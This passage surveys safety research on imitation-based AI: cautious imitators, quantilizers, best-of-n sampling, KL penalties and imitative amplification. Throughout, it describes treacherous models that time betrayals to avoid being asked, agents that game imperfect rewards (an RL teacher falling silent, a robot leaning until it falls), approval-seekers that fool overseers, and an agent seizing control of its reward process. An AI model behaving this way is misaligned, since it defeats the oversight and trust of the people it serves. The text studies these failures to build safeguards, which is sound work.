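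Christiano agreed that the sketch answered the question for Bayesian predictors and predictable humans. With humans whose choices vary, he expected something like the square of m/w, because a treacherous model could shift the probabilities slightly instead of making one clear mistake. The sketch also assumes that following honest models is safe. Another comment points out that a series of actions can be dangerous even if each comes from a different harmless model. Asking the human has to be safe too, and Christiano worried that many systems might stop to ask at the same time.

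The remaining disagreement was about the size of m/w. Cohen's best guess was that the true model is simpler than a treacherous one, because a treacherous model has to predict what the human would do and also decide when to strike. Christiano replied that a part of a program is not always simpler than the whole. A short program might generate and run a longer one that simulates the human. If models are a trillion bits long, he would not be surprised if the correct one needed 100 bits more than a treacherous one. Adding up to 100 meaningless bits to the treacherous model would then produce about 2¹⁰⁰ variants no longer than the correct model, and a method whose requirements grow in proportion to m/w would be hopeless. Neither had a way to measure the difference, which in this example is one part in ten billion of the model's length.

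Cohen and Christiano also disagreed about when treacherous models would betray the human. Cohen argued that these models have no reason to space out their betrayals, so a single question could expose many of them at once. Christiano answered that competent ones would wait for a moment when the imitator was unlikely to ask. Cohen pointed out that the imitator asks because the models in its top set disagree, so a betrayal would itself trigger a question. Cohen's reply holds as long as the true model is in the top set, but it does not limit the number of questions, since the treacherous models could still betray the human one at a time.

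### When no model on the list is right

All of this assumes that the true demonstrator is on the list. Cohen and colleagues concede that this is often unrealistic, since any computer model of a person will differ from the person. The imitator asks when its models disagree, so it may not ask when they all make the same mistake. Suppose Alice's doctor has told her not to fly for a month, and no model on the list accounts for medical advice. All of them predict that she will book a flight, and the imitator books it without asking.

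Later work shows that this assumption matters a great deal. In *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) trained language models to imitate expert models on arithmetic puzzles and mathematics problems. When the expert was a further-trained version of the same base model, so the student could represent it, plain cloning matched the expert and consulting the expert added nothing. When the student cloned solutions from outside its model family, it fell well short of the expert.

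Zhang and colleagues also prove that this problem can arise in tasks with a single step, where errors cannot accumulate. If the expert gives the best answer the student can produce only once in C demonstrations, the number of demonstrations needed can grow in proportion to C. For Christiano's block-stacking robot, if the human takes 10 seconds once in a thousand attempts, C is 1,000. Consulting the expert can help, because the student can try its own answers and learn how likely the expert was to give them. How much this helps depends on the expert. A small model's score on competition mathematics rose from 25.0% to 32.8% with one expert but only to 27.1% with another. In the block-stacking example, feedback based on the human's own probabilities would again favour dropping the blocks.

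Other methods don't need the assumption but require something else instead. If the set of policies meets a certain condition, the method in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) can avoid quadratic error growth even when no available policy matches the expert. It does this by repeatedly restarting the learner from states the expert reached. Even then, a simulated humanoid may learn to finish a backflip from the halfway point without being able to get there. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026) credits Moulin and colleagues with a 2025 method that imitates an expert from recordings alone, without assuming that the learner can represent the expert. Neither result covers an agent that has to avoid irreparable mistakes while learning.

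In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that can ask a human for help when it is unsure. They prove that, in general, any algorithm either asks constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. The risk of catastrophe and the frequency of questions can both become small if the demonstrator's policy belongs to a class that is learnable when mistakes are harmless.

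*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends this to an agent that has to perform well as well as avoid disaster. It replaces the weighted list with a test of familiarity. A standard learning algorithm proposes an action, and the agent looks for the most similar past situation in which the demonstrator chose that action when asked. If even that situation is too different from the current one, the agent asks the demonstrator what to do. Over time, the agent's average reward approaches the demonstrator's. The agent never observes the reward, so its objective still doesn't specify what is good.

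This method is easier to compute than a Bayesian posterior, but it assumes that the demonstrator's policy is in a known class and that what is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. The number of questions over T steps grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of measurements that describe a situation. Ignoring constant factors, the agent would ask about 32,000 questions in a million steps if n is 1, and about 530,000 if n is 10. A realistic description of Alice's circumstances would need many more than ten measurements, so the agent would ask at nearly every step.

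The original method is also hard to apply to neural networks. In the discussion of Cohen's post, Evan Hubinger observed that ordinary training produces a single network, not a weighted list of alternatives. Developers could train several networks and compare them, but Hubinger expected networks from the same training process to make similar mistakes. Cohen claimed to have solved the problem only for idealized Bayesian reasoning.

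In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) propose an algorithm that developers can run on existing models. Given k models, of which at least s are safe, the algorithm picks a model at random and draws an output from it. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models assign to that output, divided by the average of all k probabilities. If it rejects R outputs in a row, it abstains. With s and R both set to 1, this is the cautious imitator's rule, except that the algorithm abstains instead of asking the human.

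The risk of a harmful output is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. If two of three models each produce harmful outputs once in a million times and R is 10, the combined risk is at most one in 100,000, whatever the third model does. This relaxes the original assumption, because no model has to be a perfect copy of anyone. But safe models often give very different probabilities to the same long text, and the algorithm then seldom answers. It also doesn't protect against faults that the models share. Kalai and colleagues note that some jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety training, work on many models.

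Nobody has yet run the 2022 imitator on a realistic task. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) propose using it to restrain a reward maximizer, but they acknowledge that exact computation is intractable and that they lack the tools to test the proposal.

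## Choosing among the better things a human might do

An imitator can at best match the person it copies, even if it asks for help whenever it is unsure. A *quantilizer* is meant to do somewhat better than the person while keeping part of the safety of copying. It ranks the actions a human might take with a utility function and picks one at random from the top of the ranking. Jessica Taylor proposed the design in a 2016 workshop paper while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit. *New paper* (2015), MIRI's announcement of the work, describes a quantilizer as a compromise between a human and an agent that maximizes expected utility.

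Unlike a pure imitator, a quantilizer needs a utility function, which is an objective that specifies what is good. In a quantilizer, imitation only limits how much damage a mistake in that objective can do.

### A random pick from the top tenth

Let D(a) be the probability that the human takes action a, and let U(a) be the action's score. The designers choose a fraction q. The quantilizer goes down the ranking from the best action, adding up the human probabilities until they reach q, and then samples from this top slice in proportion to D:

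Q(a) = D(a)/q if a is inside the slice

Q(a) = 0 if a is below it

An action on the boundary gets the remaining probability. With q = 1, the agent is a plain imitator. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer that chooses only among actions the human might take.

Suppose Alice's assistant scores trips by price and arrival time but not by lost sleep. It predicts that she would book a direct train (50% likely, score 5), a train with one change (30%, score 6), an early flight (15%, score 7), a discounted dawn train (4%, score 8) or two night buses (1%, score 9). If she took the night buses, she would lose 20 points' worth of sleep.

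| q | Chance of night buses | Average score | Average hidden cost | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain imitation) | 1% | 5.76 | 0.2 | 5.56 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 6.52 | 0.4 | 6.12 |
| 0.2 | 5% | 7.30 | 1 | 6.30 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 7.60 | 2 | 5.60 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 9 | 20 | −11 |

The best q in the table is 0.2. A larger q lets in too many mediocre trips, and a smaller one gives too much weight to the night buses. Real designers would have to choose q without knowing the hidden cost. If every high-scoring trip had a large hidden cost, any q below 1 would be worse than q = 1, and only a better way of scoring trips would help.

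The safety guarantee is that no action becomes more than 1/q times likelier than under the human distribution. Inside the slice, the factor is exactly 1/q, and below the slice it is zero. The boundary action can't exceed the limit either, because it and the actions above it have a total human probability of at least q, so the share left for it is at most D(a)/q. For any hidden cost c(a) that is never negative, it follows that

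Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a) · c(a)

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times what it would be if the action were drawn from the human distribution. If one in 10,000 human-like actions is disastrous and q is 0.01, the risk of disaster is at most one in 100. Applying this bound requires knowing that disastrous actions are rare, but not which actions they are.

No other way of choosing actions gets a higher average score with the same protection. If an agent took some action with a probability above D(a)/q, a hidden cost that fell entirely on that action would break the bound. Within that limit, the agent gets the highest average score by giving the top-ranked actions the maximum probability allowed, as a quantilizer does. A comment in *Explained simply quantilizers* treats this result as the important part of Taylor's work, since the usual training of chatbots already keeps them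 close to a base policy.

The bound also helps answer an old objection to agents that settle for "good enough": they might build a maximizer to do the job for them. MIRI points out that a quantilizer is unlikely to do this if building a maximizer is very improbable under the human distribution.

### Ten times likelier at every step

The guarantee covers a single choice. If an agent quantilizes separately at each of five steps with q = 0.1, a bad choice can become ten times as likely at each step, so a bad sequence can become 100,000 (10⁵) times as likely.

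Suppose Alice's trip has five changes, and at each one she would accept a tight connection one time in ten. One tight connection does little harm, but five in a row will almost certainly leave her stranded. She would book all five only once in 100,000 times. If the score rewards speed, an assistant that picks from the top-scoring tenth of her choices at every change will book all five every time.

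The assistant could instead quantilize over whole trips. The trip with five tight connections would then come up at most once in 10,000 trips. But the assistant would have to predict and rank complete trips, and its choices would save less travel time, because nearly three quarters of the trips in the top tenth have exactly two tight connections. For an agent that works for years, the equivalent of a whole trip would be everything it ever does. Quantilizing each choice separately would be acceptable if the harm from each step added up, since the total would then rise by a factor of at most ten. But here the harm comes from the combination of tight connections.

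*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) adapts the idea to an agent that has no human to copy, moves between states and sometimes observes a false reward. Suppose 1% of states show a high reward but have a true reward of 0, and 10% of all states show a reward of at least 0.9 out of 1. At most a tenth of those high-reward states are false, so an agent that divides its time evenly among them earns a true average of at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. An agent that maximizes observed reward might settle in one false state and earn nothing. The guarantee is much weaker if the agent has to spend most of its time travelling between high-reward states.

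### When the score also leaves out benefits

Taylor's bound assumes that whatever the score omits is a cost. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examined what happens if it omits benefits too. Let I(a) be the hidden part of an action's value, so that its true value is U(a) + I(a), and suppose that the human's actions lose at most k on average through the hidden part. If no action has a hidden benefit above c, a quantilizer's average true value is at least

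average score − k/q − (1/q − 1) · c

When c is zero, only Taylor's k/q remains. The last term is needed because hidden benefits in the human's behaviour can cancel out hidden harms when k is calculated. Suppose one in 100 of Alice's trips includes a visit to her sick sister, worth 100 points that the score ignores, and another one in 100 does 100 points of damage that the score also ignores. The two cancel, so k is zero. But if the damaging trips have the highest scores, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 books only those trips.

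If hidden benefits have no upper limit, a quantilizer has no guarantee, but a plain imitator still loses at most k. If hidden losses have a limit but hidden benefits do not, the best guarantee comes from either maximizing the score or imitating. Carey's earlier post, *When to use quantilization*, suggests that an agent with a fully general task faces unlimited hidden effects in both directions, because ordinary actions can have large and distant consequences, in which case plain imitation is the only safe choice.

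According to the post, this approach is more promising for narrow tasks, provided that a modest improvement on the human is enough and that the score and the demonstrations together capture everything important. The agent also must not displace rare actions that have very large benefits. Finally, some fairly common actions must score much better than average, or there is little reason to depart from imitation.

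Carey tested the method on three simulated tasks, each with a score that differed from the true aim. In one, a car had to reach a finish line quickly, but the score measured how far to the right it was. In another, a one-legged robot had to hop forward without falling, but the score measured how far it leaned. The third was a pinball game with a known trick, trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer was assumed to dislike. To build each quantilizer, Carey ranked recordings of human play by score and cloned only the top fraction.

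In all three tasks, a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the score did badly on the true aim. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player used the trick. The quantilizers beat these maximizers every time, but only the robot with q = 0.01 did much better than its imitator. Robots with larger values of q did about the same as the imitator, and the car and pinball quantilizers did somewhat worse than theirs.

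These results differ from what the theory would have predicted, since only the pinball task met the condition for the guarantee. In that task, the hidden part of the value could only lower the value. Carey attributes the robot's success to the recordings, because those with the most forward lean were also better runs. In pinball, the top tenth of 380 recorded games is only 38, which may be too few for a network that has to learn from images. A smaller q weakens the guarantee and also leaves fewer examples to imitate.

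### Drawing several answers and keeping the best

LessWrong's *Quantilization* page describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a design anyone could build. A commenter on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, described training one as an open problem. But a simple approximation, best-of-n sampling, is already common. It draws n answers from a language model and returns the one that a reward function scores highest. The reward function is usually another model trained to predict human ratings.

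Best-of-n has the same kind of safety bound as a quantilizer, with n in place of 1/q. It can return an answer only if one of its n draws produced it, so the chance of returning that answer is at most n times its chance in a single draw. If Alice's assistant draws ten trips from its prediction and books the best-scoring one, it picks the night buses 9.6% of the time, compared with 10% for the quantilizer with q = 0.1. The cutoff is less sharp than the quantilizer's, because ten draws include a trip from the top tenth only 65% of the time.

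With a hundred draws, the chance of the night buses rises to 63%. The earlier example with three answers followed the same pattern, which *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) describes as a general problem with imperfect rewards. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) finds that the danger is greatest on hard prompts, where each extra draw is another chance to accept a bad answer by mistake. It proposes a series of acceptance thresholds that adapt during sampling.

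The damage comes from errors in the ranking. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that no reward function is better for best-of-n than one that ranks every answer correctly. But under reinforcement learning, a reward model that ranks perfectly can do worse than a less accurate one.

Adam Jermyn doubts that this approach gains much. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022), he imagines prompting a language model to write as a good person who wants to accomplish some task. A single sample is about as safe as a good person but no more capable, so it won't solve quantum chemistry. Taking the best of many samples might produce a brilliant biologist's best work, but it might also produce the work of a deceptive AI pretending to be that biologist, because both are rare outputs of the model. Jermyn concludes that a quantilizer becomes more dangerous as it becomes more powerful.

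Strong selection also requires many samples. Choosing the best of n samples provides about log₂ n bits of selection, so ten bits take about a thousand samples and twenty bits take about a million. Jermyn expects developers to gain more by training a larger model for longer.

Jermyn is right that quantilizing can multiply the chances of a breakthrough and of a disaster by at most the same factor. But the two chances need not rise together, because quantilizing filters out disastrous plans that score badly. The risk rises as much as the chance of a breakthrough only for plans whose harm the score fails to detect. A respondent to Jermyn's post objects that comparing quantilizers with the underlying model overlooks their purpose, which is to be safer than agents that aren't built on imitation at all. The respondent also worries more about an unsafe base distribution than about the filtering,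 and suggests saving computation by training a second model on the selected outputs.

Another difficulty is that quantilizing a very accurate imitator can help only where the human might do different things. If Alice is so predictable that one action has a probability of 99.9%, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 must still take that action at least 99% of the time, even if it ranks last.

### A penalty for departing from the imitator

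Developers also use reinforcement learning to push a language model towards higher rewards, and commonly hold it back with a KL penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, analyse the usual objective, in which π is the new policy, π₀ is the imitator that training started from, and r is the reward:

maximize: average r under π − β · KL(π‖π₀)

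Without the penalty, the best policy produces only the answer or answers with the highest reward. With it, the best policy is a reweighted version of the imitator:

π(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Here Z is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Korbak and colleagues read this as Bayesian inference in which the imitator is the prior and the reward is the evidence. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) connects the formula to best-of-n through a method that draws n answers and picks one at random, favouring those with higher rewards, instead of always taking the best. As n grows, the distribution of its picks approaches the reweighted distribution, and the KL divergence between the two shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

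The agent's choices depend heavily on the size of β. Suppose an imitator charters a helicopter once in a million trips and otherwise books the train, and the helicopter's reward is two points higher. With β = 1, the odds of a helicopter rise by a factor of e², or about 7. With β = 0.1, they rise by a factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million, and the agent charters one 99.8% of the time. If the imitator gave the helicopter a probability of zero, no reward could raise it.

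A KL limit is also looser than a quantilizer's, because it constrains an average over actions rather than each action. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 departs from its base distribution by at most 2.3 nats, and it can raise the probability of a one-in-a-billion action to at most one in 100 million. A maximizer with a KL limit of 2.3 nats can take the same action about 13% of the time.

Another option is to make the reward model itself pessimistic, as *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) does. Policies trained on the original reward model did much better with a KL penalty than without one, but those trained on the pessimistic model did better without the penalty. This approach needs an objective that is right or at least errs on the low side, so it gives up the protection that imitation might offer against a mistaken objective.

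### What a maximizer can do with an imitator's doubts

In a 2025 conference paper, Cohen and colleagues propose restraining a maximizer with the cautious imitator and prove that an ordinary Bayesian imitator restrains it poorly.

Part of the problem is the direction of the divergence. Training makes KL(human‖imitator) small, and the penalty keeps KL(agent‖imitator) small, but safety depends on KL(agent‖human), which can still be infinite. An agent that behaves exactly like the imitator receives no penalty, even if the imitator sometimes does things the human never would.

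The main theorem gives a reason to expect such leftover probabilities for behaviour that earns a high reward. It assumes a Bayesian imitator that considers every computable model of the human and gives more weight to shorter programs. For any simple event E that has never happened, such as the first booking of the year 2040, each model has a twin that makes the same predictions until E happens and then predicts that the human will switch to a policy with a very high reward.

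The twin needs some extra code to recognize E and search for such a policy. If this takes Δ bits, the twin's prior weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's. Until E happens, the two make identical predictions, so no amount of data can change the ratio. When it does happen, the twins hold at least a 2^(−Δ) share of the imitator's total weight. An agent that follows the high-reward policy from then on departs from the imitator by at most Δ bits:

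KL(agent‖imitator) ≤ Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v · ξ) + d

K is the length of the shortest program that computes something, U is the agent's utility function, and d is a constant for the search and bookkeeping code. The remaining term covers an input to the search, which is the target value v multiplied by the probability ξ that the imitator gave to the history so far. The agent can get arbitrarily close to the best possible value, but a target that takes longer to describe makes this term larger.

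If Δ were 30 bits, the twins would have about a billionth of the weight, so the imitator acting alone would almost never do what they predict. But a maximizer would look for this behaviour, and following it for the rest of its life would use at most 21 nats. The twins are a kind of treacherous model, like those Christiano and Cohen argued about, but here the danger comes from the agent that exploits them.

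More recordings of the human hardly help. As they accumulate, some simple events happen for the first time, so the agent has to wait for a more complicated one. But the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

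The theorem implies danger only if getting nearly the maximum reward is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues argue that this is plausible for an agent in the real world, which could secure its reward permanently by taking control of the process that supplies it. The theorem also concerns an ideal reasoner that nobody can build, and it gives no practical way to calculate Δ for a real system.

Replacing the KL divergence with another measure doesn't necessarily help. Total variation distance measures how much probability the agent moves from some behaviours to others. If designers limit this distance instead, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximize the expected reward, even if the base policy is a perfect copy of the human. A finite KL limit at least prevents the agent from taking actions that the base policy would never take.

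### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in a real language model, the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, which was trained only to predict text. The model wrote a conversation between a teacher and a student. A reinforcement learning agent took over the teacher's lines and earned a reward between 0 and 1 for each student reply, based on how positive another model rated it. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).

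The agent could depart from Mixtral by at most 10 or 20 nats in total per conversation. Cohen and colleagues built this limit into the agent because the usual fixed penalty was hard to tune. Once the agent found a rewarding strategy, the reward outweighed a small penalty, while a large penalty kept the agent from learning anything. They trained three agents with the larger limit and four with the smaller, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

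The agents tended to stop talking. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, so a teacher could collect many moderate rewards in a short space by saying nothing and getting nothing back. Most of the departure from Mixtral came at the start, because once a transcript contained several empty lines, Mixtral predicted more of them. When allowed to depart from Mixtral by 20 nats, the agent could also switch from double to single spacing, which made room for more replies. With 10 nats, it fell silent less consistently.

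GPT-3.5-turbo then judged pairs of transcripts. It preferred the base model to the 10-nat agent in 84.7% of comparisons and to the 20-nat agent in 88.7%, and it preferred the 10-nat agent to the 20-nat agent in 82.3%. In longer conversations with the same total budget, empty replies were about as frequent as in shorter ones with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, although the average divergence per token was smaller. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence rather than the divergence per token.

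A budget of 10 nats lets an agent always show a behaviour that the base model would show in only one of 22,026 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 of the conversations Mixtral learned from had a teacher who kept saying nothing, so they infer that the agent had moved further from real people than from the base model's imitation of them. Their doubt rests on a guess about the training text, where blank templates could make empty lines more common than in real lessons.

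The experiment confirms part of the theory. A maximizer pushed an imitator into simple behaviour that the imitator did not rule out, with only a small KL divergence. The experiment doesn't show that high-reward policies are generally simple, since silence is simple whatever the reward is. The agent also did not wait for an unprecedented event. Mixtral is not a Bayesian reasoner, and both it and the training process were too weak to produce the full failure, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge.

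### Staying close to the cautious imitator

Their remedy is to measure the agent's departure from the cautious imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any of its leading models gives. As long as the true model of the human is among the leading models, this lowest probability can't exceed the human's own. For any action, then,

log( π(a) / cautious(a) ) ≥ log( π(a) / human(a) )

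Averaging over the agent's actions gives

KL(π‖cautious) ≥ KL(π‖human)

So an agent that stays within a given budget of the cautious imitator also stays within that budget of the human. In the earlier example with three models of Alice, the averaging imitator gave the helicopter a probability of 0.04, so a maximizer with a budget of log 25, or 3.2 nats, could always charter one. The cautious imitator gave it zero, so no finite budget allows it. The paper sums up the new rule as "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

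In the worst case, the cautious imitator gives every action a probability of zero. The agent then cannot act within its budget, so it must be allowed to do nothing and ask the human instead. Like the cautious imitator, the agent also needs the true model to be on the list and the parameter α to be small enough.

Even a perfect guarantee of closeness to the human leaves some risk. With a budget of 10 nats, the agent could still routinely do something the human does once in 22,000 times, so protection is firmest only against actions the human would never take. A tighter budget reduces this risk but also limits how far the agent can surpass the human. Cohen and colleagues hope for moderately superhuman performance without catastrophe, and they have no plan for going further.

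The remedy also cannot be used until there is a practical version of the cautious imitator. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse a group of separately trained models as a substitute where a catastrophe is possible, without a strong argument that the group covers every important way the human might behave.

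## Imitating a human who can consult copies of the imitator

A quantilizer can outdo the person it copies only by choosing among things that person might do anyway. People do better work when they have more time and some help, so developers could instead record Alice working with a team of assistants and train a model to give the team's answers by itself. In *imitative amplification*, the assistants are copies of the model being trained. Unlike quantilizing, this method needs no utility function.

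### The loop

Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines Amp(M) as a human answering a question with access to a model M, and imitative amplification as repeatedly training M to imitate Amp(M). As M improves, the answers the human gives with its help improve too, so the training target stays ahead of M.

Suppose Alice wants to plan a month abroad. She spends ten minutes on each question and may ask the model five sub-questions, such as what the routes cost or how tiring each would be for her. In the first round the model is useless, so it learns to imitate what she can do alone in ten minutes. In the second round she can use five such answers, and the model learns to imitate what she produces with them. If every imitation is perfect, the rounds add up as follows.

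| Round | Alice's helper | Human steps behind each answer | Equivalent working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none of any use | 1 | 10 minutes |
| 2 | model from round 1 | 1 + 5 = 6 | 1 hour |
| 3 | model from round 2 | 1 + 5 + 25 = 31 | 5 hours 10 minutes |
| 4 | model from round 3 | 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 | 26 hours |

In round 4 Alice still works for only ten minutes, but her answer draws on 26 hours of work. The chance of a mistake grows too. If each step has an independent 0.1% chance of going wrong, at least one of the 156 steps fails about 14% of the time (1 − 0.999¹⁵⁶). With two more levels there are 3,906 steps, and at least one fails about 98% of the time. A failed step doesn't necessarily ruin the answer, because Alice can ask the same question in two ways and compare the results. But the copies share her misconceptions, so comparing their answers is less likely to reveal those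 than occasional slips.

Christiano named the ideal limit of the process *HCH*, for "Humans Consulting HCH". In HCH, Alice can consult a perfect copy of herself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. A real system replaces each copy with a prediction, so it can't be more capable than the algorithm that makes the predictions. Christiano suspected it would be less capable.

A reader of Christiano's post *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018) pointed out that the definition describes a fixed point, an arrangement that reproduces itself, and that there are probably many fixed points, including weird ones. For example, if Alice always repeats what her copy tells her, any answer fits the definition. A tree with a bottom level, where she has to answer alone, avoids the problem.

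### Learning to halve a problem

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, tested the loop on five small computing problems. One of them concerns a shuffle of 64 items. The model sees the shuffle and has to work out where a given item ends up after k repetitions, for k up to 63. The expert can look up where a single shuffle sends an item, and knows one trick, which is to halve the problem:

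σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))

σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x)))

Here σᵏ(x) is the position of item x after k shuffles. The expert can work out two or three shuffles without help. Once the model has learned those, the expert can use it to answer questions about four to seven shuffles, then eight to fifteen. After two more stages the expert can answer questions about up to 63 shuffles, although nobody gives the model a correct answer for 63.

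Asking a real expert for every training example would be slow, so the method has four parts that run at the same time:

1. The expert answers some questions with the model's help, and the system records every sub-question and every final answer.
2. A second model, the human predictor, learns from these records to imitate the expert.
3. The predictor takes the expert's place and answers many more questions with the model's help.
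4. The model learns to give the same answers directly.

The amplified model solved all five problems, at worst somewhat more slowly than a model trained on the correct answers. The comparison model needed tens of millions of correct examples. The amplified model needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the expert, depending on the problem, and about twice as much computation per question.

The "expert" in these experiments was a short program, because each problem had a known way of splitting it up. Christiano and colleagues say the results provide no evidence about whether people can split up interesting real problems. The results do show that the training loop can be stable even though the model learns from a target that depends on the model itself.

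### Where the values are

Amplification most closely resembles game-playing programs such as AlphaZero, which search ahead using a network and then train the network to predict the search's results. AlphaZero's search aims at winning, which the rules of the game define, whereas amplification has no such outside standard. Christiano and colleagues describe its objective as implicit in how the human coordinates the copies, and they expect the model to learn that objective while it learns to be competent.

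Their example is a choice between two designs for a public transport system. The human might ask the copies to compare costs, estimate how well each design serves different groups of passengers, and look for risks. Some of these questions are factual, but the human who combines the answers has to decide how much a faster commute for one district is worth against a lost bus route in another. The copies make similar decisions when they answer their questions, such as which passengers to consider and which of their needs to count.

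Alice's values therefore enter at every node of the tree, through the questions she thinks to ask and the weight she gives the answers. If neither she nor any copy asks about sleep, the plan will ignore it, as the faulty booking objective did. The consequences are milder, because nothing in the tree searches for itineraries that exploit the omission unless one of the copies starts such a search. Most of the training answers come from the human predictor, so the model learns Alice's judgement indirectly.

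The tree describes only where the training answers come from. The finished model answers in one go, and Christiano and colleagues expect it generally won't work through the tree's steps. The model could therefore still contain an inner planner, even if the tree it imitates is made entirely of people. For this reason, Hubinger's overview adds a check in which the human and the current model inspect the new model during training.

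### Copying the overseer or pleasing the overseer

The loop also works if the new model learns to give answers that Alice, with the model's help, rates highly, instead of imitating the answer she gives with the same help. This would be an approval-directed version of amplification.

Hubinger argued in 2020 for staying with imitation. He asked whether every model with a perfect score on its training objective would at least be trying to do what people want. No real training run reaches a perfect score, but he thought an objective that passes this test is less likely to become harmful as models get better at satisfying it. The perfect model under imitation is HCH, which is made up of people, whereas under approval it is a tree in which people alternate with machines that pick whatever answer will win a person's approval, which could be one that fools the person.

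Alice could write her own answer first and then rate how close the model's answer comes to it. Hubinger was sceptical, because Alice would still read the model's answer, and reading it could change what she considers close. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR AI, supports the general distinction. Many safety proposals use helper models to train or check a main model, and FAR AI expects these helpers to have exploitable flaws. It rates the main model's incentive to exploit them as high when the model is trained to maximize a learned reward and low when it is trained to imitate.

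Hubinger's critics focused on HCH itself. One commenter noted that human society is also made up of humans, yet often does things no sensible individual would do. Another observed that HCH is trivially safe if its members agree to answer only simple arithmetic questions, so calling it safe means little without specifying its level of ability. Hubinger accepted this. He thought a group of people with careful instructions was more likely to be too weak than dangerous.

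The instructions would have to forbid the copies from running arbitrary programs or searching through possible texts for the one they would approve of most. William Saunders worried that many problems can't be solved without such a search, in which case the dangers of maximizing approval would return inside the tree. A misleading argument or a threat could also corrupt one copy and then spread to others. Limiting each copy to short messages would make this harder, but complex work might then require the copies to follow procedures that none of them understands.

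Christiano and the research group Ought nevertheless moved from imitation towards approval. Wei Dai, a frequent participant in these debates, summarized their reasons in a comment based on emails from the previous year. Christiano worried mainly about the case where Alice and her helpers become too capable for the new model to match. Getting as close as possible to a target the model can't reach can then produce bad results, unless the designers have a sophisticated notion of "close". The block-stacking robot that learned to drop its blocks had this problem. Saunders added that approval makes experiments with human participants easier, though he would still have used imitation wherever possible.

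Dai suggested that the overseer simplify as a teacher does for a child, making the tasks harder until the learner stops keeping up and then trying something easier. Like Hugh slowing down so that Arthur can match him, this teaches the model only what is already within its reach. Even in their 2018 paper, Christiano and colleagues expected many important applications to learn a reward function from the amplified human and then maximize it. Hubinger's argument for imitation is about a perfect model, while the block-stacking example supports Christiano's worry about the imperfect models that developers will actually have.

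### How exact must the copy be?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, thought exact imitation was the interesting idea in Christiano's plan. People who train a program by testing it can check that it does its job, but not that it does nothing else. Yudkowsky's example is a program that solves a Rubik's Cube and also makes the computer's memory emit mobile phone signals. An exact copy of a trustworthy human would have no such hidden behavior, because it would do only what the human would do.

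If the copy is inexact, the protection depends on the kind of error. Yudkowsky would accept a copy that was just like Christiano except five IQ points less intelligent, but not one that was merely good enough for people to mistake it for a human. The second copy could still have any harmful feature that people can't detect.

He also argued that imitating a person exactly is harder than outperforming them. A program that plays Go so much like the nineteenth-century master Shusaku that scholars can't tell the difference is harder to build than one that beats him. Likewise, a person is far more intelligent than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. A machine that could copy a human mind exactly would therefore probably be more capable than any human. Its makers would need to trust it before using it, but the purpose of building it was to learn how to trust such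 a machine.

Christiano agreed with nearly all of this. He replied that perfect imitation would solve the problem but wasn't plausible, and that he wasn't relying on it. He aimed to train imperfect imitations that make plenty of mistakes but never optimize for something harmful. A more capable overseer would examine how the weaker model reaches its answers, and other techniques would help find situations in which it might behave badly. If that worked, an imitation could be much less capable than the original and still be safe.

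This reply gives up much of what made imitation attractive. The copycat's safety argument required only comparing the machine's actions with Alice's. Christiano's version also requires somebody to recognize harmful optimization inside a model, which the imitation loss doesn't measure. He considered both required techniques hard to develop and said he would be largely convinced his approach was doomed if either proved impossible.

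Yudkowsky's other main objection was to the tree, because a system made of good people doesn't automatically do good things. He imagined people who each work for one day and pass messages without anyone seeing the whole, and compared them to the man in John Searle's Chinese room, who follows rules for manipulating Chinese characters without understanding any Chinese. If the whole understands something that no member understands, the members can't apply their values to it. Yudkowsky asked how people who can learn algebra by the end of the day, but nothing more advanced, could together invent a method that depends on second derivatives, except by running a program they don't understand.

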